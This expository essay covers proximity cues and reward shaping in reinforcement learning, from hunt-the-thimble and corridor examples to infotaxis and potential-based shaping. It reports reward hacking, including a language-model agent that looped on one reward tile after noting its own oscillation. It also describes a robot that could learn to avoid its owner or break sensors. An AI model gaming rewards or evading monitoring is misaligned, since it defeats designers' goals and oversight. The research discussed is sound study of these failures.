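# Proximity cues toward a hidden goal: what they reveal about a designer's intention and how learners exploit them

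## Hidden goals, rewards and proximity cues

In the children's game of hunt the thimble, one player hides a small object in a room and the others search for it. In many versions, the hider tells a searcher far from the thimble that they are "cold", and one who moves towards it that they are "getting warmer". In another version, the hiders sing louder as the searcher gets closer. The searcher gets only these reports on distance, never a description of the hiding place.

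A proximity cue is a local signal of how near a learner is to a goal, or of whether its last step brought it nearer. The call of "warmer" in a game of hunt-the-thimble is one example. Parents and teachers give such cues when they praise a half-finished job. Engineers build them into the training of robots and computer programs, which might otherwise take a very long time to succeed at anything. In each case, the designer of the cue wants something, and the learner has to act on the cue without seeing what that is. This often works, but sometimes the learner collects the cue and neglects the goal. Some computer programs do this, much as a child might step back and forth near the thimble to keep hearing "warmer".

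### A corridor with a beeper

A small version of the game can define the terms. A corridor has six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with a prize buried in cell 5. The learner starts in cell 0 and steps one cell left or right on each turn (a step left from cell 0 leaves it in place). A beeper sounds after every step that brings the learner nearer to the prize, and only then. The walk ends when the learner reaches cell 5.

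The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The learner's current situation is its *state*, here the number of its cell. Its *actions* are "left" and "right". A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. "Always right" is a policy, and so is "right from even cells, left from odd ones", which never takes the learner past cell 1.

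A *reward* is a number that the learner receives after a step. Suppose that the reward is 1 for reaching the prize and 0 for every other step. The *return* of a walk is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. It equals r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, "always right" reaches the prize on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A learner that arrived on the twenty-fifth step would have a return of about 0.08. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the return that a learner can expect from that state onwards. Under "always right", cell 4 has value 1, cell 3 has value 0.9, and so on down to about 0.66 for cell 0.

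Reward and value are easy to confuse. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, use honey to distinguish them. Eating honey is the reward, while opening the jar or walking to the right grocery aisle has value because it leads to that reward. A beep in the corridor indicates value, since it marks a step into a cell with better prospects, but no reward has come yet. Much of the trouble with proximity cues starts when a designer uses them as rewards.

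### Two ways to hide a goal

Sometimes a learner is rewarded only when it reaches a prize whose location it doesn't know. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*. A learner that moves at random will eventually find the prize and can learn from that, so the cue only saves time. In *FindView*, Ishikawa and Aoki (2022) trained a learner of this kind to turn a virtual camera inside a 360-degree picture, one degree at a time, until the view matches a target photograph. Stopping on exactly the right view earns 10 points, and stopping nearby earns less. A further reward, which they call "Warmer-Colder", adds 0.1 points for each degree the view moves closer to the target and subtracts 0.1 for each degree it moves away.

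In the other case, the designer cares whether the learner reaches the goal, cell 5, but the learner's reward is the same either way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a set of small grid puzzles built this way. Each has a visible reward R, which the learner tries to maximise, and a hidden performance function R*, which the experimenters use to judge it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) applies the same split to agents built on language models. In one of its puzzles, an object on the direct path gives 5 visible points and then randomises 90% of the agent's later actions. The hidden score subtracts those 5 points, and the agent sees the object described only as an "item".

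In an intermediate case, the reward is real but invisible. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with its own corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the learner's starting cell, and a large coin lies at the far right. Both coins always give a reward, but the learner sees it only if it has already pushed a button, which incurs a penalty. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that an untried option is excellent until experience shows otherwise. In this corridor, an optimistic learner walks to the near coin and sees no reward, so its estimates for both coins stay the same and it goes to the near one again.

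Parisi and colleagues then add what amounts to a proximity cue. Every empty cell now carries a penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. The optimistic learner still takes the small coin, because doing so ends the penalties sooner. The penalties shrink steadily towards the right, so a learner could have used them to work out where the large coin lay, but this one only tried to keep its penalties low.

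The general framework behind this example is the monitored Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The monitored version adds a component that either passes each reward on to the learner or replaces it with a blank. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a process "hopeless" if its rewards never become observable. The learner may know exactly which cell it is in but still not see the reward.

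A cue can make an otherwise hopeless case learnable, but only with further assumptions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees a situation, acts and gets feedback, but never sees the reward (0 or 1). The follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022), points out that finding the best policy from such data is impossible without further assumptions, even when the feedback contains everything needed to decode the reward. Suppose the beeper in the corridor has a high tone and a low tone, one for "warmer" and one for "colder", and the learner isn't told which is which. "High means warmer" and "high means colder" then fit every possible walk equally well.

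Xie and colleagues assumed that the feedback depends on the situation and the action only through the reward. A good step must therefore get the same feedback in cell 1 as in cell 4. This lets the learner sort its steps into two kinds, though it still needs a further hint to tell which kind is good. When the learner receives no reward for reaching the goal, it has to rely instead on assumptions about how the cue was produced.

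### Payment, evidence or message

Suppose the learner steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and hears a beep. There are three ways to take it.

- As **payment**, the beep is worth a point, and the learner arranges its steps to hear as many as it can, even if that means shuttling between two cells for ever (a *positive reward cycle*).
- As **evidence**, the beep rules out cells 0 to 2 as hiding places, and the learner walks on to the right until it has pinned the prize down.
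- As a **message**, the beep is a sign that whoever installed the beeper wants the learner at the prize, and the learner keeps going to cell 5 even if the battery dies halfway.

In the plain corridor, a learner takes the same path whether it treats the beeps as evidence or as a message. A Geiger counter's clicks are evidence of radiation, but nobody means anything by them. A message has a sender, who chose it for a purpose and may have overlooked something. If there is a hole in the floor of cell 3 and the beeper sounds there as usual, a learner that thinks about the sender can suspect that the designer didn't know about the hole. A method called inverse reward design formalizes this kind of reasoning mathematically.

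Ho and colleagues argue for reading rewards as messages, using the example of a toddler, Maria, who is trying to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then has to leave the room, but Maria carries on and gets the box open. If she had been trying only for the smiles, trying would have lost its value once they stopped, just as a forager gives up a path that no longer leads to honey. Ho and colleagues think Maria takes the smile to mean "you are on your way towards opening the box!" The example is only an illustration and isn't evidence about real toddlers. Some experimental support comes from *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), which found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. This finding is about people's expectations and doesn't show whether harmless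 punishments do work as well.

The camera program in *FindView* has no such choice, because training pushes it towards whatever raises its total reward. Ishikawa and Aoki added the "Warmer-Colder" signal to that total, so the signal works as a reward, whatever its name suggests.

### What makes a cue faithful

The *true reward* scores behaviour as the designer would want it scored. The *proxy reward* is the one the designer wrote down, and it may differ. For example, if the learner earns a point per beep, the proxy is the number of beeps. Roughly, a cue is faithful when following it serves the true reward, and there are at least three ways to make this precise.

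A cue meets the *best-policy standard* as long as the policy that is best by the cue is also best by the true reward. The standard goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which shows which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. This is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants a reward function to compute an optimal policy can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

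The *ranking standard* requires the cue to put all policies, including bad ones, in the same order as the true reward does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there is any pair of policies for which one function scores the first policy strictly higher and the other scores it strictly lower. In their example, the owner of a household robot has true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3 for a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen, but simplifies them to a proxy of 1 point per room. Cleaning everything is the best plan under both. But if the robot can't clean every room, the proxy ranks the attic plus the bedroom (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). The proxy therefore meets the best-policy standard but not the ranking standard.

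Almost every proxy fails on ranking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions at random, the only proxies that never reverse a preference are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Randomised policies cover all the gradations between the deterministic ones, so any difference in the weights will lead to a disagreement about some of them. If the learner has only a finite list of policies to choose from, like the robot's eight possible cleaning plans, less trivial proxies can also avoid reversing a preference.

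The *identification standard* is whether an observer could work out the goal from the cue. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that this is often impossible, even with unlimited data, because several reward functions fit the same observations. Suppose one designer wants the prize dug up and another wants somebody at the far end of the corridor to shut a window. Both would install the same beeper, so an observer couldn't tell the two goals apart from any number of beeps. This ambiguity does no harm during the walk to cell 5, but it starts to matter once the learner has arrived, or if somebody moves the prize.

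A cue can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In the corridor, a single beep on the step from cell 4 to cell 5 shows where the prize is, so the beeper is excellent for locating it. But if each beep is rewarded with one point and γ = 0.9, the learner does better by shuttling back and forth than by walking to the end, so as a reward the beeper fails even the best-policy standard.

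*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) draws similar distinctions from the designer's perspective. The designer may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of whole step-by-step histories, for instance because the learner's route matters.

From here on, "faithful" means faithful by the best-policy standard unless stated otherwise. The theory of reward design mostly uses this standard, and the ranking standard is too strict to separate useful cues from useless ones. However, the best-policy standard doesn't cover learners that stop short of the best policy, as many do in practice. This is why Skalse, Howe and colleagues chose to compare all pairs of policies.

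### Exploited cues and wrong cues

If the installer crossed two wires, the beeper would sound on steps away from the prize. A learner that trusted it would conclude that the prize is at the left end and stay there. The faulty beeper would have misled this learner, but the learner would not have exploited anything. The learner that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 hears only correct beeps, so rewiring would fix the first learner's problem but not this one's.

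*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same distinction when it tries to define *reward hacking*, which usually means earning a high proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. If the signal was never a good proxy, poor results from optimizing it are arguably not reward hacking.

With real systems it can be hard to say which of the two has happened. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the *AI Safety Gridworlds* puzzles to language models as text, without telling them the objective. In one puzzle, Boat Race, the track is a small circuit with arrow tiles that give a reward when the boat moves onto them, and the hidden score measures progress around it. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and straight back off it. In the run printed in the paper, it noted in its reasoning that it had been oscillating,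 and continued. Its hidden score averaged 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did laps and averaged 48.42.

The arrows do point round the track, so the cue itself seems correct. GPT-5-mini's exploitation of it looks more like settling for the first behaviour that earned reward than shrewd maximising, because its visible reward was also poor, averaging 9.43 against 24.07 for the model that did laps.

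Nobody had told GPT-5-mini that the goal was to complete laps, either. Çağatan and Zhao tested how much this matters on another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when it was told to complete laps. They conclude that the prompt is not the main cause of the gap between this model and the Thinking model, because the Thinking model scored far higher with no instructions. That seems too strong, since the instruction raised the Instruct model's score by 31 points and left it 26 points behind the Thinking model.

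The reverse case also occurred in the same experiments, where a model satisfied a hidden goal without understanding it. In a puzzle that tests whether the agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the letter I on the map for an item to pick up and walked straight onto the interruption tile, which earned it a high hidden score of 41.27.

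## Using a cue to search for the goal

A learner that already wants the prize can treat a cue purely as evidence of where the prize is. It assigns a probability to every possible hiding place and updates these probabilities after each reading. Because the learner can't see which cell holds the prize, its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, one in which part of the state is hidden. It has to act on its *belief state*, which consists of its own position and its current probabilities.

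### Sixteen cells and four answers

Suppose the corridor has 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15, and the prize is equally likely to be in any of them. The learner has to dig to find out whether it's standing on the prize. The beeper now works only on request. After moving from one cell to another, the learner asks and hears whether it got warmer or colder. If it moves from cell a to a higher-numbered cell b, "warmer" means that the prize is to the right of their midpoint, (a + b)/2, because those are the cells nearer to b.

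A move from 0 to 15 has its midpoint at 7.5, so "warmer" leaves cells 8 to 15. Moving back to 8 (midpoint 11.5) and hearing "warmer" leaves 8 to 11. Moving on to 11 (midpoint 9.5) and hearing it again leaves 10 and 11, and a fourth "warmer" after stepping back to 10 leaves only 10. No plan can guarantee finding the goal with three answers, because three yes/no answers have only 2³ = 8 possible combinations and there are 16 cells.

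Real cues are often wrong, and *Bayes' rule* allows for this. The learner multiplies each cell's probability by the chance of getting that reading if the prize were there, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the beeper is correct 90% of the time, "warmer" after the first move raises the probability of each cell from 8 to 15 from 6.25% to 11.25% and lowers that of every other cell to 1.25%. The learner hasn't ruled out any cell, but it now puts 90% on the right half. A second "warmer" from the same comparison would raise that to almost 99% if the beeper's errors are independent.

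*Entropy* measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the cells. Sixteen equally likely cells have an entropy of 4 bits, and a known location has an entropy of 0. A reliable answer that halves the possibilities removes one bit, while the first answer from the 90% beeper removes only about half a bit.

So far, we have counted only answers, not steps. The four answers above took 15 + 7 + 3 + 1 = 26 steps. If the learner had asked after every step instead, it would have heard "warmer" ten times on the way to cell 10 and "colder" in cell 11, and then turned back. That makes 11 answers and 12 steps. The two plans are equally good if an answer counts as much as two steps. If an answer counts for less, the learner should ask after every step, even though it learns very little from the early answers. The answer after the first step removes only a third of a bit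 of uncertainty on average, because the learner was already 15/16 sure of hearing "warmer".

### Where climbing fails

A learner that asks after every step barely needs to estimate probabilities. It can keep going while it hears "warmer" and turn round when it hears "colder". Bacteria do something similar when they follow rising concentrations of a nutrient (*chemotaxis*).

*Optimality theory of stigmergic collective information processing by chemotactic cells* (Kato and Kobayashi, 2025) models a cell with no memory. In this model, the cell's best policy is a random walk biased towards neighbouring spots of higher value (expected return). Climbing a cue is therefore a good policy if the cue rises and falls with value. But value depends on the layout of the surroundings as well as on the target.

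If the prize is just behind a wall and the only door is ten steps to one side, a position's straight-line distance from the prize is a poor guide to its value. If the beeper measures that distance, every step towards the door gives a colder reading, so a climber stays at the wall. A learner rewarded for closeness can get stuck there too. A learner that reasons from the same readings can work out that the prize is behind the wall and, if it knows about the door, accept colder readings on the way to the prize. A second, weaker signal source can also trap a climber, because once it reaches the local peak at that source, every neighbouring spot is colder and it stops.

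Some cells get round the problem by changing the cue. Kato and Kobayashi model a population of cells that release and break down their own chemical as they move, so that its concentration gradually comes to track value. Kato and Kobayashi cite the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose cells can find the goal of a complex maze together.

Odour in turbulent air often gives a searcher no gradient to follow. The moving air breaks the scent into scattered patches, so a searcher far from the source gets a whiff and then nothing for a long time. Standing still and averaging the readings would take very long there, because the average concentration can fall exponentially with distance from the source.

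### Infotaxis

*‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) proposed a search rule for these conditions. The searcher moves on a grid and has a model of how often whiffs should arrive at each position relative to the source. After every time step, it uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for where the source is, even when no whiff arrives, because the absence of a whiff makes a nearby source less likely. It then calculates how much the entropy of these probabilities should fall if it moves to each neighbouring cell or stays put, and it picks the option with the largest expected fall.

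If p is the probability that the source is in the cell and S is the current entropy, the expected change is

p × (−S) + (1 − p) × (ρ₀ΔS₀ + ρ₁ΔS₁ + …),

where ρₖ is the probability of getting k whiffs there and ΔSₖ is the change in entropy that they would bring. The first term covers the case where the searcher finds the source and its entropy drops to zero. As Shraiman put it in Scientific American's *Helping Bomb-Sniffers Make Sense of Scents*, "boy, you've really localized it!" This term draws the searcher towards likely locations, and the other one towards places where it would learn something even if the source isn't there. Whiffs are more frequent near the source, so looking for information tends to bring the searcher closer.

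In simulations without wind, the searcher spiralled outwards until it had picked up enough whiffs to head for the source. With wind, it zigzagged much as moths do, though Vergassola and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't imply a similar mechanism. For large initial distances, the average search time grew in proportion to the distance, whereas the time needed to average out the noise grows exponentially with it.

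It isn't obvious why reducing uncertainty about the goal's location as fast as possible should also bring a searcher to it quickly. Vergassola and colleagues argued that the expected search time has a lower bound that rises with the entropy of the searcher's belief about that location, so a fast searcher must reduce entropy. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, object that this bound holds only if the searcher picks up no cues along the way. They prefer an older argument from robot navigation, that a searcher can choose its moves well only when its belief is concentrated on a few locations.

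Loisy and Eloy also measured how far infotaxis falls short of the best possible search. Nobody can compute the best search exactly, because even on a 10-by-10 grid, the possible beliefs after 100 steps outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. To approximate it, they trained larger and larger neural networks until the results stopped improving. These networks cut the average search time by 20–50% compared with infotaxis in one dimension and by 5–15% in two. In one dimension, infotaxis does badly when it goes a long time without a cue, because it searches all the way to one end of the line before trying the other. Better searchers move back and forth over a widening stretch.

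Infotaxis is reliable, though. Under almost all the conditions Loisy and Eloy tried, it missed the source in fewer than one search in 1,000. Four simpler rules, such as heading for the most likely cell, typically failed in more than 1% of searches, and often in more than 10%. Infotaxis failed more often when whiffs were so informative that the searcher could locate the source from a distance. Its entropy was then zero, so no move could lower it further, and the searcher moved in a loop without ever reaching the source.

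Loisy and Eloy fixed this by counting distance as well as uncertainty. They estimate the number of steps remaining as D + 2^(H−1) − ½, where D is the expected distance to the source and H is the entropy. Their searcher picks the move with the lowest expected logarithm of this estimate. For 16 equally likely cells, the uncertainty part is 7.5, the average number of wrong cells a searcher would check before finding the source if it could jump freely between cells. Once the searcher knows the location, only D is left and it walks straight there. The rule performed very close to the trained networks in the cases they compared, but in two and three dimensions it was unreliable when whiffs were very rare.

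All these searchers need a reasonably accurate model of how the cue spreads. *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment* (2014) reports that infotaxis still works with moderate modelling errors, but its success rate drops quickly when the searcher badly over- or underestimates the real conditions.

### A cue in the wrong direction

Sometimes a learner has to move away from the goal to read the cue. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested several planners on a small grid with two goal cells, one giving a reward and the other a loss. The reward and loss were assigned to the cells at random on each trial. A cue cell at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which cell held the reward, but reaching it required a detour of several steps. Each planner had 200 trials of at most 25 steps.

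| Planner | Visited the cue | Reached the rewarding goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, standard preferences | 0% | 45.0 ± 3.5% |
| Expected free energy, loss-averse preferences | 100% | 99.5% |
| Planner with an information requirement | 100% | 84.0 ± 2.6% |
| Q-MDP | 1% | 36.5 ± 3.4% |

*Expected free energy* comes from active inference, a theory of behaviour with roots in neuroscience. It scores a plan by the information the plan should bring and by how well the plan's expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) call these epistemic value and extrinsic value. The standard planner's score therefore includes information, but the planner never went to the cue.

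The planner's preferences explain why. They assign a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to nothing at all. The planner penalizes each outcome by the negative logarithm of its probability, so a step with no reward has a penalty of 6.9 (−ln 0.001), the same as a loss. A blind choice between the two goals has an average penalty of only about 3.5. The cue's yes/no answer is worth at most 0.69 (ln 2), far too little to offset several steps without a reward. The planner therefore went straight to the nearest goal without checking the cue. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a blind choice was worse than waiting, the planner visited the cue every time and failed on only one trial.

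Kouw's own planner sets a minimum for the information its plans are expected to provide. No plan in this experiment could meet that minimum, so the weight on information rose to its ceiling of 1,000, compared with 1 in the standard planner. With so much weight on information, the planner always went to the cue. Its failures came afterwards, when it got stuck in the dead end because no goal was within the six steps it planned ahead.

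Q-MDP, an older method, plans as though all uncertainty will resolve on its own, so it never acts just to gain information. Kouw had it plan ten steps ahead, which rules out a short planning horizon as the explanation.

The loss-averse planner did better without an explicit demand for information, so the experiment doesn't show that planners need one. Performance depended on how each planner weighed delay against the risk of choosing wrongly.

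### Paying to see the reward

In these searches, the learner can tell when it has succeeded. In a monitored decision process, like the corridor with two coins and a button, it may not be able to tell. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework with the example of a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the house. When the owner is out and no sensor is in range, the robot sees no reward, even though spilling water is just as bad then.

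A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. If the robot treated the two alike, it could conclude that spilling water in an empty house is as good as washing the dishes. It might also learn to avoid its owner or break the sensors to escape negative rewards. Parisi and colleagues keep the monitor separate from the rest of the environment so that the robot can learn the penalty for a spill while somebody is watching and take it into account when nobody is.

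Often the learner can give up some reward to look. In the coin corridor, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, which reduces the reward, but the learner has to press the button to find this out. It should look only while what it sees could still change what it does. In some of the experiments in *Beyond Optimism*, each look subtracts 0.2 from the reward, a small coin is worth 0.1 and the large coin is worth 1. Switching from a small coin to the large one gains 0.9 on every later visit (ignoring discounting), which soon makes up for several looks, but looking again after settling on the large coin only loses reward.

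An optimistic learner never presses the button, so Parisi and colleagues separated exploring from seeking reward. Their learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including pressing the button. When the least-tried action has been tried too few times, the learner goes to try it as quickly as it can, regardless of the reward it expects. Otherwise, it follows its best current estimate. The required number of tries grows only with the logarithm of time, so the learner spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. Of the six methods compared, only this one found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. It can take many steps because it tries every action in every state, but this is feasible on the small grids used in the tests.

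Some rewards can never be observed, however long a learner tries. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a learner that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. Their learner first makes enough attempts to observe every reward, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen, so it takes the gold. This gives the best worst-case result, though the learner will sometimes miss a treasure chest. The attempts have to come first because a learner that assumed the worst from the start would also avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe.

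A learner can also guess the rewards it can't see from similar ones it can. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this on a simulated plant-watering robot. In some cases the robot came close to the best policy even though some rewards never became visible, but in others it guessed wrongly and behaved badly. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the robot draw several candidate models of the reward and choose a policy that does well on the worst few of them.

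### Wanting the prize

Every method in this section assumes a learner that aims to reach the prize. Parisi and colleagues include this in their definition, in which the learner aims to maximise all its rewards, including those it can't see. A cue doesn't supply that aim. The infotactic searcher can locate the source exactly and still not go there, and the simplest fix Loisy and Eloy suggest is to require it to go. Likewise, if a learner's own reward is the same whether or not it reaches the prize, even a perfect map of the corridor gives it no reason to go there. A designer can supply a reason by rewarding the learner for getting closer.

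## Paying the learner for getting closer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal at the same time. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never get that far by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away.

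The bicycle circled near the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected rewards while heading towards the goal, for about half of each lap, and received no penalty for heading away during the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

The six-cell corridor can reproduce this. Suppose the designer pays 1 point for each step towards the prize, nothing for a step back, and P points for the prize itself, with γ = 0.9. A learner in cell 4 is one step from the prize. Taking that step earns 1 + P and ends the walk. The learner can also step back to cell 3, forward to cell 4, and so on for ever, which earns

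0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + 0 + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74.

A learner that maximises its return will therefore take the prize only if it is worth more than about 3.74. If the prize is worth 1, the best policy from cell 0 is to walk to cell 4, collecting a point on each step, and then shuttle. This gives a return of 6.55, compared with 4.75 for walking straight to the prize.

The less the learner discounts future rewards, the larger the prize must be. With γ = 0.99, the prize has to be worth more than 48.75, and without discounting no finite prize is enough. To choose a large enough prize, a designer would need to know how much the learner could earn from every loop in the environment.

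### Charging for the way back

The obvious repair is to charge for steps back. Ng and colleagues worked out how much to charge. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the learner then receives the true reward plus a *shaping reward* of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward. This holds for any potential, including a badly wrong one.

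The proof takes only a few lines. Follow any walk through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. After N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the walk goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does. The value of a state under any policy therefore changes from V(s) to

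V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Adding a potential-based cue to the true reward subtracts the same amount from every policy's value at a given state, so the policies' order stays the same. The combined reward therefore meets both the ranking standard and the best-policy standard, which almost no other proxy does.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the prize, so that it rises from −5 in cell 0 to 0 in cell 5. The shaping reward is now 1 for the last step from cell 4, −0.8 for a step back from cell 4 to cell 3, and 1.1 for the return. A round trip still gains a small −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, but repeating it for ever adds up to exactly 1. Finishing is worth 1 + P, so any prize above zero makes finishing better than shuttling.

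Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any shaping reward without the potential-based form can lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For each such shaping reward, there is some environment and some true reward for which it changes the best policy. Roughly, such a reward gives different totals for different routes between the same two states. One can then construct a case where the true reward is higher for the route with the lower shaping total, but by less than the difference between the shaping totals.

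Other forms can still work. The beeper that gives a reward of 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back does no harm in the corridor if the prize is worth 10. But a designer who doesn't know the environment and the true reward well enough to check has no guarantee that any other form will work.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, but an ideal choice would be the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor with a prize of 1, those values are 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3 and 0.81 in cell 2. The total reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while stepping back to cell 2 gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The learner no longer has to look ahead, because every wrong move immediately gives a negative reward and every right move gives zero.

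A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train anything, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of them. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step lost the learner 1 point. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so a learner heading for the goal got about 0.8 cells closer per step on average. They set the potential to −(Manhattan distance)/0.8, where the Manhattan distance counts cells along the rows and columns. A cell 8 moves from the goal gets a potential of −10, because the trip should take about 10 steps. Shaping made learning faster, even with a potential half that size.

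In a harder version, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags already collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the task. This formula treats the learner as always halfway to its next target. This potential also sped up learning, though a designer could write it down knowing only the approximate length of the route.

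### A first opinion

Many learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*. Each Q-value estimates the return the learner can expect from taking a particular action in a particular state and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. The table needs starting values, which are often all zeros.

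Wiewiora's note *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first appeared in 2003) compares two such learners. One receives a potential-based shaping reward, and the other instead starts with all its table entries for each state s raised by Φ(s). If the two go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts. The shaped learner receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as extra reward, and the same two terms enter the other learner's update through its higher initial estimates for the next state and the current one. Their entries for a state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so a learner that chooses by comparing its actions' values will behave identically in both cases.

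So for such a learner, a fixed potential amounts to an initial estimate of which states are promising. The designer supplies it as reward, but it affects the learner as evidence would, and later experience can correct it. A beeper that rewards every step forward and never penalizes steps back has no equivalent initial estimate, because the learner can keep collecting reward forever by stepping back and forth.

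Wiewiora points out that if the initial Q-values are too low, the number of steps a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high, the learner tries everything, and the number of steps grows only polynomially if the environment has no randomness.

Even a perfect potential can help little if it doesn't suit the starting values in the learner's Q-table. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the learner still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 1, even the right moves at first turn out worse than estimated, so the learner has to try all the alternatives. Starting at −1, a mildly bad move can look better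 than untried ones, so the learner repeats it. Starting at 0 worked much better. Starting values are hard to set when a neural network replaces the table, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones, where the walk ends.

### Conditions on the guarantee

In the proof, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanished because the walk never stopped. Most training consists of *episodes* that do stop, so the term remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. A learner should choose the second, but the shaped rewards for entering them include 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, respectively, so it chooses the first for any γ above 10/99.

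The remedy is to set the potential of an episode's final state to zero. Grześ applies this to time limits too. If the trainer stops a walk after 50 steps, the state where it stops counts as terminal for that walk, even if the learner passes through the same state with its usual potential on another walk. The final zero removes the potential that the learner has built up. If the episode instead continued forever in the goal state, the learner would lose the same amount in total, a little at each step.

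Taking back the shaping reward at the goal can make success look bad. Suppose the corridor's potential is the cell number, from 0 to 4, and zero at the prize. Stepping from cell 4 onto a prize worth 1 then gives a reward of 1 − 4 = −3. This is still the best move, because shuttling back and forth for ever is worth −4, but the learner has to learn this. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid the problem by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so that the last step always has a positive reward.

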